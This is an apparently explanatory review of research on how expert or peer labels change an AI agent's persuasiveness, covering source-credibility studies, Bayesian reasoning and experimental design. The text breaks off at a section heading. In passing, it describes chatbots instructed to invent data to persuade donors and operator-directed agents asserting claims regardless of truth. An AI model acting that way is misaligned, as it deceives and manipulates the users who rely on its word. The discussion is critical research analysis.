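# How an AI agent's apparent authority affects its power to persuade

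## What a speaker's authority adds to an argument

Source credibility is how knowledgeable and honest a listener thinks a speaker is. Social psychologists have studied its effect on persuasion since the 1940s, often by attributing the same message to different sources. The question now also applies to conversational agents, which are programs that talk with a user in text or speech and usually run on a large language model. Embodied agents raise it too, since they have a body the user can see, either a robot or an animated character. A developer can present such an agent as a doctor, a tutor or a fellow student by changing a line of text, so it matters how much this presentation affects how persuasive the same argument is.

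A woman asks her doctor, a friend and a chatbot whether she can take a certain sleeping tablet with her blood-pressure medicine, and each tells her, in the same words, that the combination is safe. How much evidence each answer gives her should depend on how likely that speaker would be to say "safe" if the combination were dangerous. The doctor has medical training and the woman's medical record. The friend may have taken both medicines without harm, which is some evidence but not much. The chatbot may draw on more pharmacology than either, but she cannot tell how often it is wrong or whether its company has instructed it to recommend the tablet.

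### Knowledge, honesty and power

Credibility has two parts, knowledge and honesty, and a speaker can have one without the other. A pharmacist paid by a drug's manufacturer may know the drug's risks and hide them, while an honest friend may know nothing about them. Listeners can rarely observe a speaker's knowledge directly, so they rely on expertise cues such as a title, fluent speech, technical wording or a citation. These cues produce perceived expertise, the listener's belief about how much the speaker knows, which may be wrong.

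A speaker can also have power over the listener, as when a supervisor gets a worker to do something without knowing more about it than the worker does. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, summarise an older scheme by the psychologist Herbert Kelman, in which expert sources lead people to take a view as their own, attractive sources lead them to identify with the speaker, and powerful sources produce compliance. Compliance means doing what the speaker suggests whether or not one's view has changed. A role such as teacher or doctor confers formal authority, while control over rewards and penalties confers real authority. Researchers have begun to vary the two separately in robots. An experiment that records only what people did, and not what they thought afterwards, cannot show whether the speaker's knowledge or the speaker's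 power influenced them.

### The same article under two names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes the classic experiment, in which history students at Yale read a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions of the day: whether antihistamines should stay on sale without prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of a source. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, 93.7% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*.

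In Hovland and Weiss's study, students' opinions moved towards an article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when its source was trusted and 6.6% when it was not (cases that moved towards the position minus cases that moved away). Students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% on a quiz. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people are less likely to accept what an untrusted source says, but learn it just as well. They described the listener's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". The effect varied widely by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36.0% for the trusted source and zero for the untrusted one. On cinemas, the untrusted source, a film-gossip columnist, did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, with 16.7% against 12.9%. The main figures are based on the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

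The experiment's design limits what we can conclude about expertise in two ways. American students in 1951 saw Oppenheimer as more honest than *Pravda* as well as more knowledgeable, so the gap in persuasion reflects credibility as a whole. The experiment also had no neutral source, so the expert's status may have increased persuasion or the distrusted name may have reduced it. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation and asked for a neutral baseline. Comparisons between an expert chatbot and a peer chatbot have the same ambiguity.

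Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points to roughly 12%, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4 points to roughly 14%. The rise is an instance of the sleeper effect, a delayed gain in persuasion when people remember a message but no longer connect it with the source that made them doubt it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, describe a long dispute over whether the effect exists, including a 1973 review that found it so unreliable that it advised researchers to give it up. Their own pooled analysis found the effect when the arguments and the doubtful source both had a strong initial impact, people were able and motivated to think about the message, and they learned who the source was after reading it. The Yale booklets met this last condition because they named the source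 at the end.

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 53 data sets covering 4,502 people. Credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by 0.42 standard deviations straight after the message and by 0.23 at a second measurement, on average about two weeks later. The analysis left out studies whose participants had not noticed the difference in credibility, so these figures apply only when people notice it. In one of the older experiments in the set, conducted at Yale, the credible source's advantage began at 0.35. Three weeks later it was 0.02 among people who heard no more about the source and 0.75 among those whom the experimenters reminded of it. Someone who consults a chatbot every day is regularly reminded of the source, so the fading seen in the Yale experiment may not occur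 with chatbots.

An expert's influence can also grow with time, even when the arguments are weak. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) reports three experiments that paired weak arguments with a credible source and directed some participants' attention to the source. In the first, 215 students read campaign material from an invented student party, whose weak proposals included cameras to show the length of the queue at the registrar's office. Among students who had answered questions about the candidates rather than the proposals, support for the party grew over about 45 minutes when the candidates were credible and the proposals weak. Apparently, people who focus on the speaker can forget that the arguments were weak.

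*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and found that a high-credibility source usually persuades more than a low-credibility one, but that high credibility is sometimes a liability. Pornpitakpan grouped the variables that alter the effect into features of the source, message, channel, receiver and destination, and noted that researchers had concentrated on messages and receivers. An expert title therefore doesn't add a fixed amount of persuasive power.

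### Two routes to persuasion

One influential explanation for the variation is that people can form a view in two ways. On the central route they weigh the arguments, and on the peripheral route they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's standing, without thinking much about the issue. Petty and colleagues argued that the listener's stake in the issue helps determine the route, and they designed an experiment that varied argument, source and stake independently.

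The researchers told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was considering a compulsory final examination in each student's main subject. Half heard that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might come in ten years. All of them then listened to a recording by the same man. Half were told that its content came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school. The strong version of the recording used statistics and data, for example that test scores had recovered at universities with such an examination. The weak version used opinion and anecdote, such as the story of the author's friend who had sat the examination and now had a prestigious post. Both versions were the same length and made eight arguments. The table gives the students'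 attitudes to the proposal as standardised scores, where higher means more favourable. A separate group that heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Arguments and source | High personal stake | Low personal stake |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert | −0.58 | −0.64 |

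When the examination would affect the students themselves, strong arguments raised agreement by an average of 1.1 points over weak ones, and the expert source raised it by about 0.1. When the examination was ten years away, the expert source raised agreement by 0.7 points and strong arguments by 0.3. In that condition, weak arguments from the expert source, the Carnegie Commission, were nearly as persuasive as strong ones.

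Only the two groups that heard strong arguments with a high stake ended up reliably more favourable than students who had heard nothing. When the stake was low, students were more favourable if the speaker was labelled an expert than if the arguments were credited to a high-school class, but Petty and colleagues could not show that the expert label made anyone more favourable than they would have been anyway. The arguments also changed how expert the speaker seemed. Students rated his qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a wider gap than the label produced (6.8 against 5.7). An AI agent that argues well will therefore seem expert whatever its title.

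Chaiken (1980) had drawn a similar distinction between systematic processing, in which people examine the content, and heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as "experts can be trusted". In Chaiken's experiment, a speaker's likability mattered more when people were little involved, and the number of arguments mattered more when they were highly involved. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can count arguments without thinking about them, so they held the number constant and varied the quality.

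The pooled evidence supports only part of this account. Kumkale and colleagues found the largest effect of credibility, 0.75, among people who had no attitude on the topic and little knowledge of it. That effect fell to 0.35 by the second measurement, which is consistent with people using credibility as a shortcut. Among people who already held an attitude, credibility had about the same effect when the topic mattered to them (0.33) as when it did not (0.31). These results do not show the sharp contrast that Petty and colleagues drew, but the comparison is imperfect because the analysis included only studies that measured attitudes at least twice after the message, and few of those varied the strength of the arguments. On this evidence, listeners' lack of knowledge about a subject predicts the influence of an expert title better than their lack of interest does. This matters for chatbots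 because many people consult them about subjects they do not know.

### How much a speaker's word should count

Talk of shortcuts can suggest that a careful listener would ignore the speaker altogether. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, argue otherwise. Their example is medical advice, which deserves a different reception from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. They treat a speaker's statement as evidence and apply Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If h is the claim and e is the fact that the speaker asserts it, then

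P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / [P(e|h) × P(h) + P(e|not h) × P(not h)].

P(h) is how strongly the listener believes the claim before hearing the assertion, and P(h|e) is how strongly they believe it afterwards. The speaker affects P(e|h), the chance of hearing the assertion if the claim is true, and P(e|not h), the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how informative the assertion is.

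In the sleeping tablet example, suppose the woman starts at 0.5, with no idea whether the combination is safe. A doctor who would say "safe" 90% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it is not has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The doctor's saying "safe" should raise the woman's belief to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. A friend whose figures are 60% and 40% has a ratio of 1.5 and should raise it to 0.60. A speaker who would say "safe" whether or not it is has a ratio of 1, so her belief should stay at 0.5. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a listener who initially doubts the claim.

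| Says "safe" when true | Says "safe" when false | Likelihood ratio | Belief from 0.5 | Belief from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ratio can also be below 1. If a speaker is more likely to make a claim when it is false than when it is true, hearing the claim should lower belief in it.

The arithmetic also shows why neither expertise nor honesty can substitute for the other. Expertise lets a speaker tell whether a claim is true, and honesty makes what the speaker says depend on whether it is true. If either is missing, the two percentages are equal. An agent whose operator has told it to persuade people of a claim will make that claim whether or not it is true. Its word alone should therefore not change anyone's belief, even if it was trained extensively on medicine and is accurately labeled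 an expert.

Usually the listener does not know whether the speaker has been given such an instruction, so she has to allow for the possibility. Hahn and colleagues do this by averaging over a reliable and an unreliable version of the speaker, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot reports as candidly and as well as the doctor, and a 40% chance that it would say "safe" regardless. The chance of hearing "safe" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 if the combination is safe, and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 if it is not. Her belief should rise to 0.64, well short of 0.82. Even if the candid version never made a mistake, her belief should rise only to 0.71, because she would still doubt the chatbot's honesty. Hahn and colleagues find that belief levels off in the same way for any partly reliable source, no matter how strong the evidence it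 reports.

An agent arguing for one side may still offer reasons, and a listener can judge those on their merits. If it names a clinical trial and she can look the trial up, the trial counts as evidence. But the agent will have picked the reasons that favour its side. She needs to ask how good a case it could have made if the claim were false, and a very capable persuader could have made a good one. The agent's skill in argument therefore makes a plausible argument weaker evidence, at least for the parts she cannot check.

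Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on whether people reason in roughly this way. In one, 97 sixth-form students in Wales read short dialogues and rated how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, a man calls a drug safe because tests had found no side effects. He cites either one test or fifty, which he read about in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. More evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and fifty tests in *Science* raised them by more than the sum of the separate effects, as a multiplicative rule predicts. In the other experiment, 120 undergraduates reported their own belief that an energy drink works, before and after reading a strong, a weak or a very weak argument from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The source made a reliable difference only for the weak argument. The strong argument persuaded from either source.

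The results show that people combine source and content when they attend to both, which the two-route experiments had not set out to measure. But they are a lenient test of the theory, because Bayes' theorem allows a better source to either increase or reduce the effect of better evidence, depending on the person's initial belief and the strength of the argument. The second experiment showed both patterns. The rating scale was also too coarse to recover each person's likelihood ratio, so these data can't establish whether participants gave the source the right weight.

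The same framework explains at least one way expertise can backfire. Hahn and colleagues describe work on faint praise, in which a referee writes only that a university applicant is punctual and polite. If the referee is well placed to judge academic ability, the failure to mention it is informative and should lower the applicant's chances. The same sentence from a less informed referee should do little harm.

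### Rival expectations for machines

Researchers have started from incompatible expectations about how people treat a machine that speaks with authority. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply the rules of social life to computers, television and other media automatically and without believing that they should. They took established findings about how people treat one another and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one person. For instance, people speak more kindly of someone's work when that person is the one asking, and participants likewise rated a computer's performance higher when that computer asked than when a different one did. Reeves and Nass counted 35 studies of this kind, and in related work merely calling a television set a specialist improved viewers' opinion of its programmes. They attribute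 the response to evolution, since for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. They allow that people can override it by thinking, but say that this takes effort and is hard to sustain.

Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found evidence against the thesis that people treat computers just as they treat people. They had 130 students discuss by text which items to save after a plane crash in the desert. Every student received replies from the same prepared scripts, but some believed a computer program was answering and others believed it was a student next door. Those who thought they had a human partner wrote longer comments (34.9 words against 27.9) and made over four times as many remarks to do with the relationship (11.9 on average against 2.8), such as compliments, questions to the partner and the occasional insult.

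Yet the students rated the supposed program and the supposed person as equally expert. The sample was modest and could have missed a difference, and the partner, which took its lines from a lookup table, was much simpler than a current language model. Still, the result suggests that people can judge a partner's sociability and expertise separately, so a user may take a machine's advice without wanting to befriend it.

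The other expectations mainly concern advice. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the human alternative. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Researchers commonly measure both by weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. Over-trust is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

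The expectations lead to different predictions about how persuasive an agent will be when presented as an expert rather than a peer. If people apply their social rules to machines, the expert version should be more persuasive by roughly as much as a human expert would be, with the largest gain on subjects the user knows little about. Under algorithm aversion, users trust both versions less from the start, and a title may not make up for a visible error. If people over-trust machines, they already take being a machine as a sign of expertise, so an agent that introduces itself as a fellow learner may be only slightly less persuasive. But weight of advice alone cannot separate appreciation from over-trust. Moving four-fifths of the way towards the advice is sensible if the agent is nearly always right, but shows too much trust if it is wrong half the time.

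## Designing a fair comparison between an expert agent and a peer

Suppose the company behind the chatbot in the sleeping tablet example wants to know whether users accept its answers more readily when it introduces itself as a pharmacist rather than as another patient. It could give each version to half its users and compare the results, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. The two versions might give different answers, users might not notice the introduction, or the test might include too few people to detect a realistic effect.

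### Three contrasts that look alike

Comparing a pharmacist with a patient tests the effect of apparent expertise. Comparing a human pharmacist with a pharmacy chatbot tests whether people respond differently to a machine when both speakers count as experts. Comparing an instruction a nurse receives from a ward manager with the same instruction from a colleague tests the effect of power. A result from one of these comparisons does not carry over to the others.

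Some published results are easy to mistake for evidence about whether an expert persuades more than a peer. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) credited the same messages to an expert AI model or a human policy expert. Both sources were called experts, so the experiment cannot show whether an expert persuades more than a peer. *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) used expert and non-expert labels for both humans and AI, which allows comparisons of experts with non-experts and of humans with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI changed attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did. The canvassers chose their own words, so the result shows who was more persuasive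 but does not measure the effect of being called an expert.

The choice of peer also affects what the comparison measures. A fellow patient has less training than a pharmacist, but is more like the user and may have taken the drug. If the patient version persuades as well as the pharmacist version, similarity or experience may have made up for the missing training. The label "a member of the public" better isolates the effect of apparent knowledge, while "another patient" is closer to what a company would use. An additional group shown no label would provide the neutral baseline that Hovland and Weiss's experiment lacked.

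### Keeping the words the same

Developers usually make an agent seem expert by instructing the language model to behave like an expert, which also changes the answers it writes. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) built eight versions of a chatbot that asked people to donate to a fictional wildlife charity. They instructed the authoritative versions to draw on data, make statements and say "we", and the submissive ones to sound hesitant, ask questions and say "I". They also told every version to invent realistic data or stories to suit its character. The authoritative and submissive chatbots may therefore have made different claims, and this difference could have affected donations.

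Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested the effects of wording and labels separately. They prepared advice on eight money problems in three styles, keeping the facts, figures and recommendations the same: the neutral analysis of an AI assistant, the structured, principle-based manner of a certified financial planner, and the informal, first-hand manner of an online forum. Their 285 US participants saw the advice with correct labels, wrong labels or none. Even without labels, people rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, by up to 0.60 standard deviations. Correct labels added little to this difference. But AI-style advice scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on overall quality when it was wrongly labelled as a planner's or a forum's than when it had no label.

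A researcher who tested only the correctly labelled versions could easily have credited the planner's title with an advantage that came mostly from the writing. But Kapadia and colleagues collected ratings of short texts and did not measure financial decisions. Each style also combined tone, structure and reasoning, so they could not tell which of these mattered.

The strictest control is to show everyone the same text and change only the name above it. This isolates the label's effect, but participants can't ask questions. Researchers can keep some of the back-and-forth by having participants read a finished transcript, or by giving both groups the same prepared replies, as Shechtman and Horowitz did. Prepared replies are awkward when a user asks something unexpected.

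In a live conversation, the nearest equivalent is to give everyone the same model with the same hidden instructions and change only the introduction users see. The conversations may still diverge, because people may question an expert more, or less, than a peer. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 12 people talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot running a language model. The four people who met a version instructed to act as a professional adviser asked 19 follow-up questions, compared with 7 and 6 in the other two groups. Vonschallen and colleagues think differences between the participants probably explain this. If a label did prompt more questions, though, the agent would have more chances to persuade. The extra replies would be part of the label's influence in ordinary use, but the two groups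 would no longer be hearing the same words.

To measure how much the writing and the label each contribute to persuasion, a tester can vary both. The model writes either as a pharmacist or as a patient, and the user sees either a pharmacist's or a patient's label, which makes four groups. The effect of the label is the difference in persuasion between the two labels within each style of writing, averaged over the styles. Several topics are better than one, since a single text may happen to suit one of the labels.

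### Choosing what to measure

"Persuasive" can refer to several outcomes, and each leaves something open.

| Outcome | In the sleeping tablet example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | How safe the woman thinks the combination is, before and after the answer | Whether she acts on it |
| Choice | Which of two tablets she picks | Whether she would have picked it anyway |
| Compliance | Whether she takes the tablet that the agent recommends | Whether she believes it is safe |
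| Reliance | How far her estimate of the risk moves towards the agent's | Whether the agent deserved it |
| Rated persuasiveness | The score she gives the answer | Whether it changed her view or her behaviour |

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure reliance by weight of advice, which as a formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

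A user who puts the chance of next-day drowsiness at 40%, hears 80% from the chatbot and settles on 60% gave the chatbot's estimate a weight of (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5.

The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the chatbot says 42% and the user moves from 40% to 46%, perhaps on second thoughts, the weight is 6 / 2 = 3. Averaged with the earlier 0.5, this gives a meaningless 1.75. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which compares two AI advisers with a human expert, describes two remedies. One is to drop the cases in which the advice was within five units of the first estimate, then count any ratio below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. The other is to fit a single weight, w, to all the cases by least squares and keep it between 0 and 1. If "gap" is the advice minus the initial estimate and "move" is the final estimate minus the initial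 one, then

w = Σ(gap × move) / Σ(gap²).

For the two cases above, w = (40 × 20 + 2 × 6) / (40² + 2²) = 812 / 1,604, or 0.51, so the unstable case has little effect on the result. Cutting off the ratios can also hide resistance. A user who resents the expert title and moves from 40% down to 30% has a weight of −0.25, which would be counted as 0.

Ratings are easier to collect than decisions, but the two can favor different agents. Genç and colleagues had 360 people chat for three minutes with one of the charity chatbots and then decide how much of a virtual €10 to donate. People rated the pessimistic versions, which dwelt on loss and death, lower than the optimistic ones on trust (by 0.22 points) and competence (by 0.37 points), yet gave them slightly more. This is weak evidence that pessimism raises donations, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty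 and the money was not real. But it is a reason to measure what people do and not rely on trust ratings alone.

In the same experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more also gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. This is consistent with the first result because only the chatbot version was randomly assigned, not trust. Generous people may both trust more readily and give more, in which case making a chatbot more trustworthy would not raise donations.

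In the robot pilot, different measures of persuasion gave conflicting results even within a small group. Participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each decision, the robot argued for the option the participant had given the least, and the participant decided again. Participants complied in 22 of 36 cases, but their general attitudes to the topics showed no sign of change. Two said afterwards that the robot was not persuasive at all, although one of them had complied all three times. The table compares the three versions of the robot, each tested with four people.

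| Version of the robot | Times people complied, out of 12 | Average increase for the option it recommended | Rated persuasiveness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clothes | 6 | 46% | 4.67 |
| Jacket and glasses | 7 | 22% | 4.17 |
| Jacket, glasses and adviser instructions | 9 | 37% | 5.17 |

The adviser version scored highest on compliance and ratings, but people moved most with the robot without clothes. Two unusual participants may explain that last result, and 12 participants are too few to establish the order. Still, a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could argue for either version, so testers should name their main outcome before collecting data.

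*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provides stronger evidence that changes in attitude may not match changes in behaviour. Conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by over 10 percentage points, but their effects on people's support for a petition were unrelated to their effects on signing. A tester who is worried about users' behaviour should therefore measure it directly.

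### Checking that people noticed

If a label has no effect, people may not have noticed it. In the charity experiment, an authoritative manner had no reliable effect on donations. But when Genç and colleagues asked a separate group of 193 people to describe the chatbots, only 59% could tell whether theirs was authoritative or submissive, while 89% could tell whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Fewer than one in four recognised the submissive manner when the chatbot was also optimistic, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. An analysis of the chatbots' text found that the instructions about authority had changed little except how often the chatbots said "I". The lack of a reliable effect on donations is therefore weak evidence that authority does not matter.

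A good check is to ask users what the introduction said, whether they believed it, and how knowledgeable the agent seemed. The last question matters because an agent that argues well may seem expert whatever its label, as Petty and colleagues' results suggest. If users think the "patient" knows as much as the "pharmacist", the test in effect compares two experts. These questions should come after the main outcome is measured, so they do not draw attention to the label.

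The main analysis should keep everyone, including people who fail the check, because dropping them can undo the random assignment. People who doubt a human label may differ from people who doubt an AI label, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped those who failed in an additional analysis, they lost 29 people from the AI-label group and 74 from the human-label group, and the estimated gap between the labels grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points.

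### How many people a test needs

People's views vary widely whatever label they see. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation, which measures this spread, works out at about 27 in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on disclosure labels, and ranged from 18 to 28 across the labels that Teigen and colleagues tested. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With n people per label, the smallest difference they can then reliably detect is

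difference = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n),

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. With a standard deviation of 27 and 50 people per label, this is 2.8 × 27 × 0.2, or about 15 points. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of people needed for a chosen difference:

n = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)².

For a 5-point difference, n is about 460 per label.

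Fifteen points would be a large effect for a label. Kumkale and colleagues found that credible sources had an average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations over non-credible ones, which would be about 11 points on this scale. The gap between an expert and a peer is likely to be smaller still, because a peer is not a discredited source.

Asking for people's views both before and after the message makes a test more sensitive, because much of the variation in their final views was there beforehand. If the two ratings correlate at r, adjusting for the first multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r². The last column of the table assumes r = 0.8.

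| Difference to detect, in points | People per label, rating after only | People per label, rating before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 115 | 40 |
| 5 | 460 | 165 |
| 3 | 1,270 | 460 |

Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after the message, and planned for 500 people per label to detect a 3-point difference. Testing whether a label matters more in one situation than another takes far more people. In the four-group design above, detecting a 5-point difference in the label's effect between the two writing styles takes four times as many people as detecting an average label effect of 5 points.

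### When the difference is not significant

Suppose the expert comes out 6 points ahead in a test with 50 people per label. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −5 to 17 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes differences large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. Teigen and colleagues tested about 50 people per label and found the expert label 1.5 to 7 points ahead of the non-expert label in all six comparisons. None of the differences was significant, but they warn against concluding that the expert label had no impact.

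To show that a difference is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test, which Lakens explains in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). The tester first decides on the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points. The tester then runs two tests, one to see whether the data rule out an expert lead of 5 points or more, and the other to see whether they rule out a peer lead of that size. If the data rule out both, the tester can treat the labels as practically equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

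The tester should justify the threshold and set it before seeing the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where researchers use 9 points on a 100-point back pain scale because that is where patients begin to say they feel slightly better. A chatbot tester might ask how much users' beliefs have to change before they act differently.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* includes a test of this kind with 1,500 people. Labelling a chatbot as AI changed its persuasiveness by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the researchers could rule out an effect as large as their threshold of 3.7 points. In the same experiment, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no label, which shows that the measure could detect an effect. With 50 people per label and a standard deviation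 of 27, the 90% interval would extend about 9 points either side of the estimate, so no result could show equivalence within 5 points. Showing that would take about 500 people per label, even if the true difference were zero.

### Short trials and ordinary use

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that most research in this area measures short-term attitude change in randomised trials, which is not enough to understand how language models persuade. Researchers value trials for their control over variables, but they cannot control a live conversation, which develops differently with each user. Users also have different ideas of what a chatbot is. In transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, Wardle and colleagues found participants who dismissed it as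 naive or gullible. An expert title might impress one user and sound like a corporate script to another. In addition, many participants are paid volunteers who meet the agent once, for a few minutes, with little at stake, whereas real users choose a chatbot, return to it and live with the results.

Wardle and colleagues nevertheless call trials essential, and there is no good substitute for them here. People who consult a chatbot that calls itself a pharmacist probably differ from people who prefer to ask another patient, so comparing the two sets of users without random assignment would mix the effect of the label with differences between the people. Random assignment solves this problem even if no two conversations are alike, as long as the groups differ only in the label at the start. The trial then measures the label's average effect over all the conversations it leads to, but it doesn't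 show how the label produces that effect.

The artificial setting is the more serious problem, and it could bias results in either direction. Petty and colleagues found that an expert label mattered more when listeners had little at stake, so volunteers may respond to it more strongly than a woman deciding about her own medicine. But she may also know less about her medicine than volunteers know about the topics in a trial, and credibility matters more to people who know less about a subject.

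Researchers can narrow the gap by using real decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested attitudes and then whether people would give real money to charity, and the AI outdid the canvassers in both tests. A company could go further by randomly varying the introduction its users see and following their decisions for months. The company would need its users' consent. Wardle and colleagues condemn an experiment in which researchers released persuasive chatbots on a Reddit forum without permission.

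## Testing the label: expert, layperson, human or AI

A source label is a statement of who or what produced a message. Researchers can change the label while keeping the message the same, and it is the easiest expertise cue to vary on its own. They were testing such labels on machines decades before chatbots could discuss medicine.

### Specialist televisions and robots

In the television experiment that Reeves and Nass describe, everyone watched the same news and entertainment segments. One group watched all of them on a set labeled "news and entertainment television". The other group watched the news on a set labeled "news television" and the entertainment on one labeled "entertainment television". The second group rated the news as more informative and objective, and the entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable.

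Reeves and Nass took this as evidence that people defer to a specialist machine as they do to a human expert. Paul Dourish, a computer scientist then at Apple, objected in a review of their book that the result might reveal more about American broadcasting than about deference to machines. Viewers know something about who makes the news and how, and may reasonably expect better news from an organisation that makes nothing else. Reeves and Nass had also suspected that viewers were thinking of specialist networks rather than specialist sets, and a second experiment supported the idea. If so, the sign worked by changing what viewers believed about the programme's maker, which is a sensible way to use a label. The same could be true of a chatbot called a "medical AI", if users take the name as information about its training.

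In *Are specialist robots better than generalist robots?*, Sah, Yoo and Sundar (2011) had a humanoid robot give 38 people a six-minute exercise lesson, describing it to some as a specialist and to the rest as a generalist. The description affected people's emotional trust in the robot. People who tend to become absorbed in an experience were also more likely to rate the specialist as more intelligent. But with about 19 people per version, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, which is twice the average effect of source credibility in Kumkale and colleagues' pooled data. When a study this small finds an effect, the estimated effect is usually too large.

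### Four labels on the same argument

Teigen and colleagues compared human and AI sources, which neither of the experiments above did, and also varied the source's expertise. They had GPT-4 write arguments of about 100 words on health, finance and politics, and showed them to 199 people in the UK under one of four labels. For health, where the argument recommended an invented stomach drug called Celunova, the labels were a medical doctor, an average UK citizen, an AI trained on medical data, and "AI-generated". For finance and politics, a financial or political analyst replaced the doctor. The table gives the average persuasiveness ratings, out of 100.

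| Label | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Specially trained AI | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

Averaged over the table, human labels scored 14 points higher than AI labels of the same rank, while expert labels scored about 5 points higher than non-expert labels of the same kind. On health, even the average citizen label scored 14 points higher than the specially trained AI label.

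Most of the gaps between humans and AI were statistically significant, but the smaller gaps between experts and non-experts were not. The expert label's consistent lead is still suggestive, though the same people rated all three subjects, so the three results are not independent.

Participants read a dialogue in which a woman called Diane recommends Celunova to a man called Robert and shows him a post about the drug. They rated how likely Robert was to take it, not how likely they were to take it themselves, so someone who trusts AI but thinks that most people don't would have given the AI a low score. Robert also hears the recommendation from Diane before he sees the post. In a pilot, people had rated the expert sources as more reliable than the non-expert ones, but Teigen and colleagues suspect that Diane, as a second source, weakened the effect of the expert label in the main experiment.

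### A professional title for an AI

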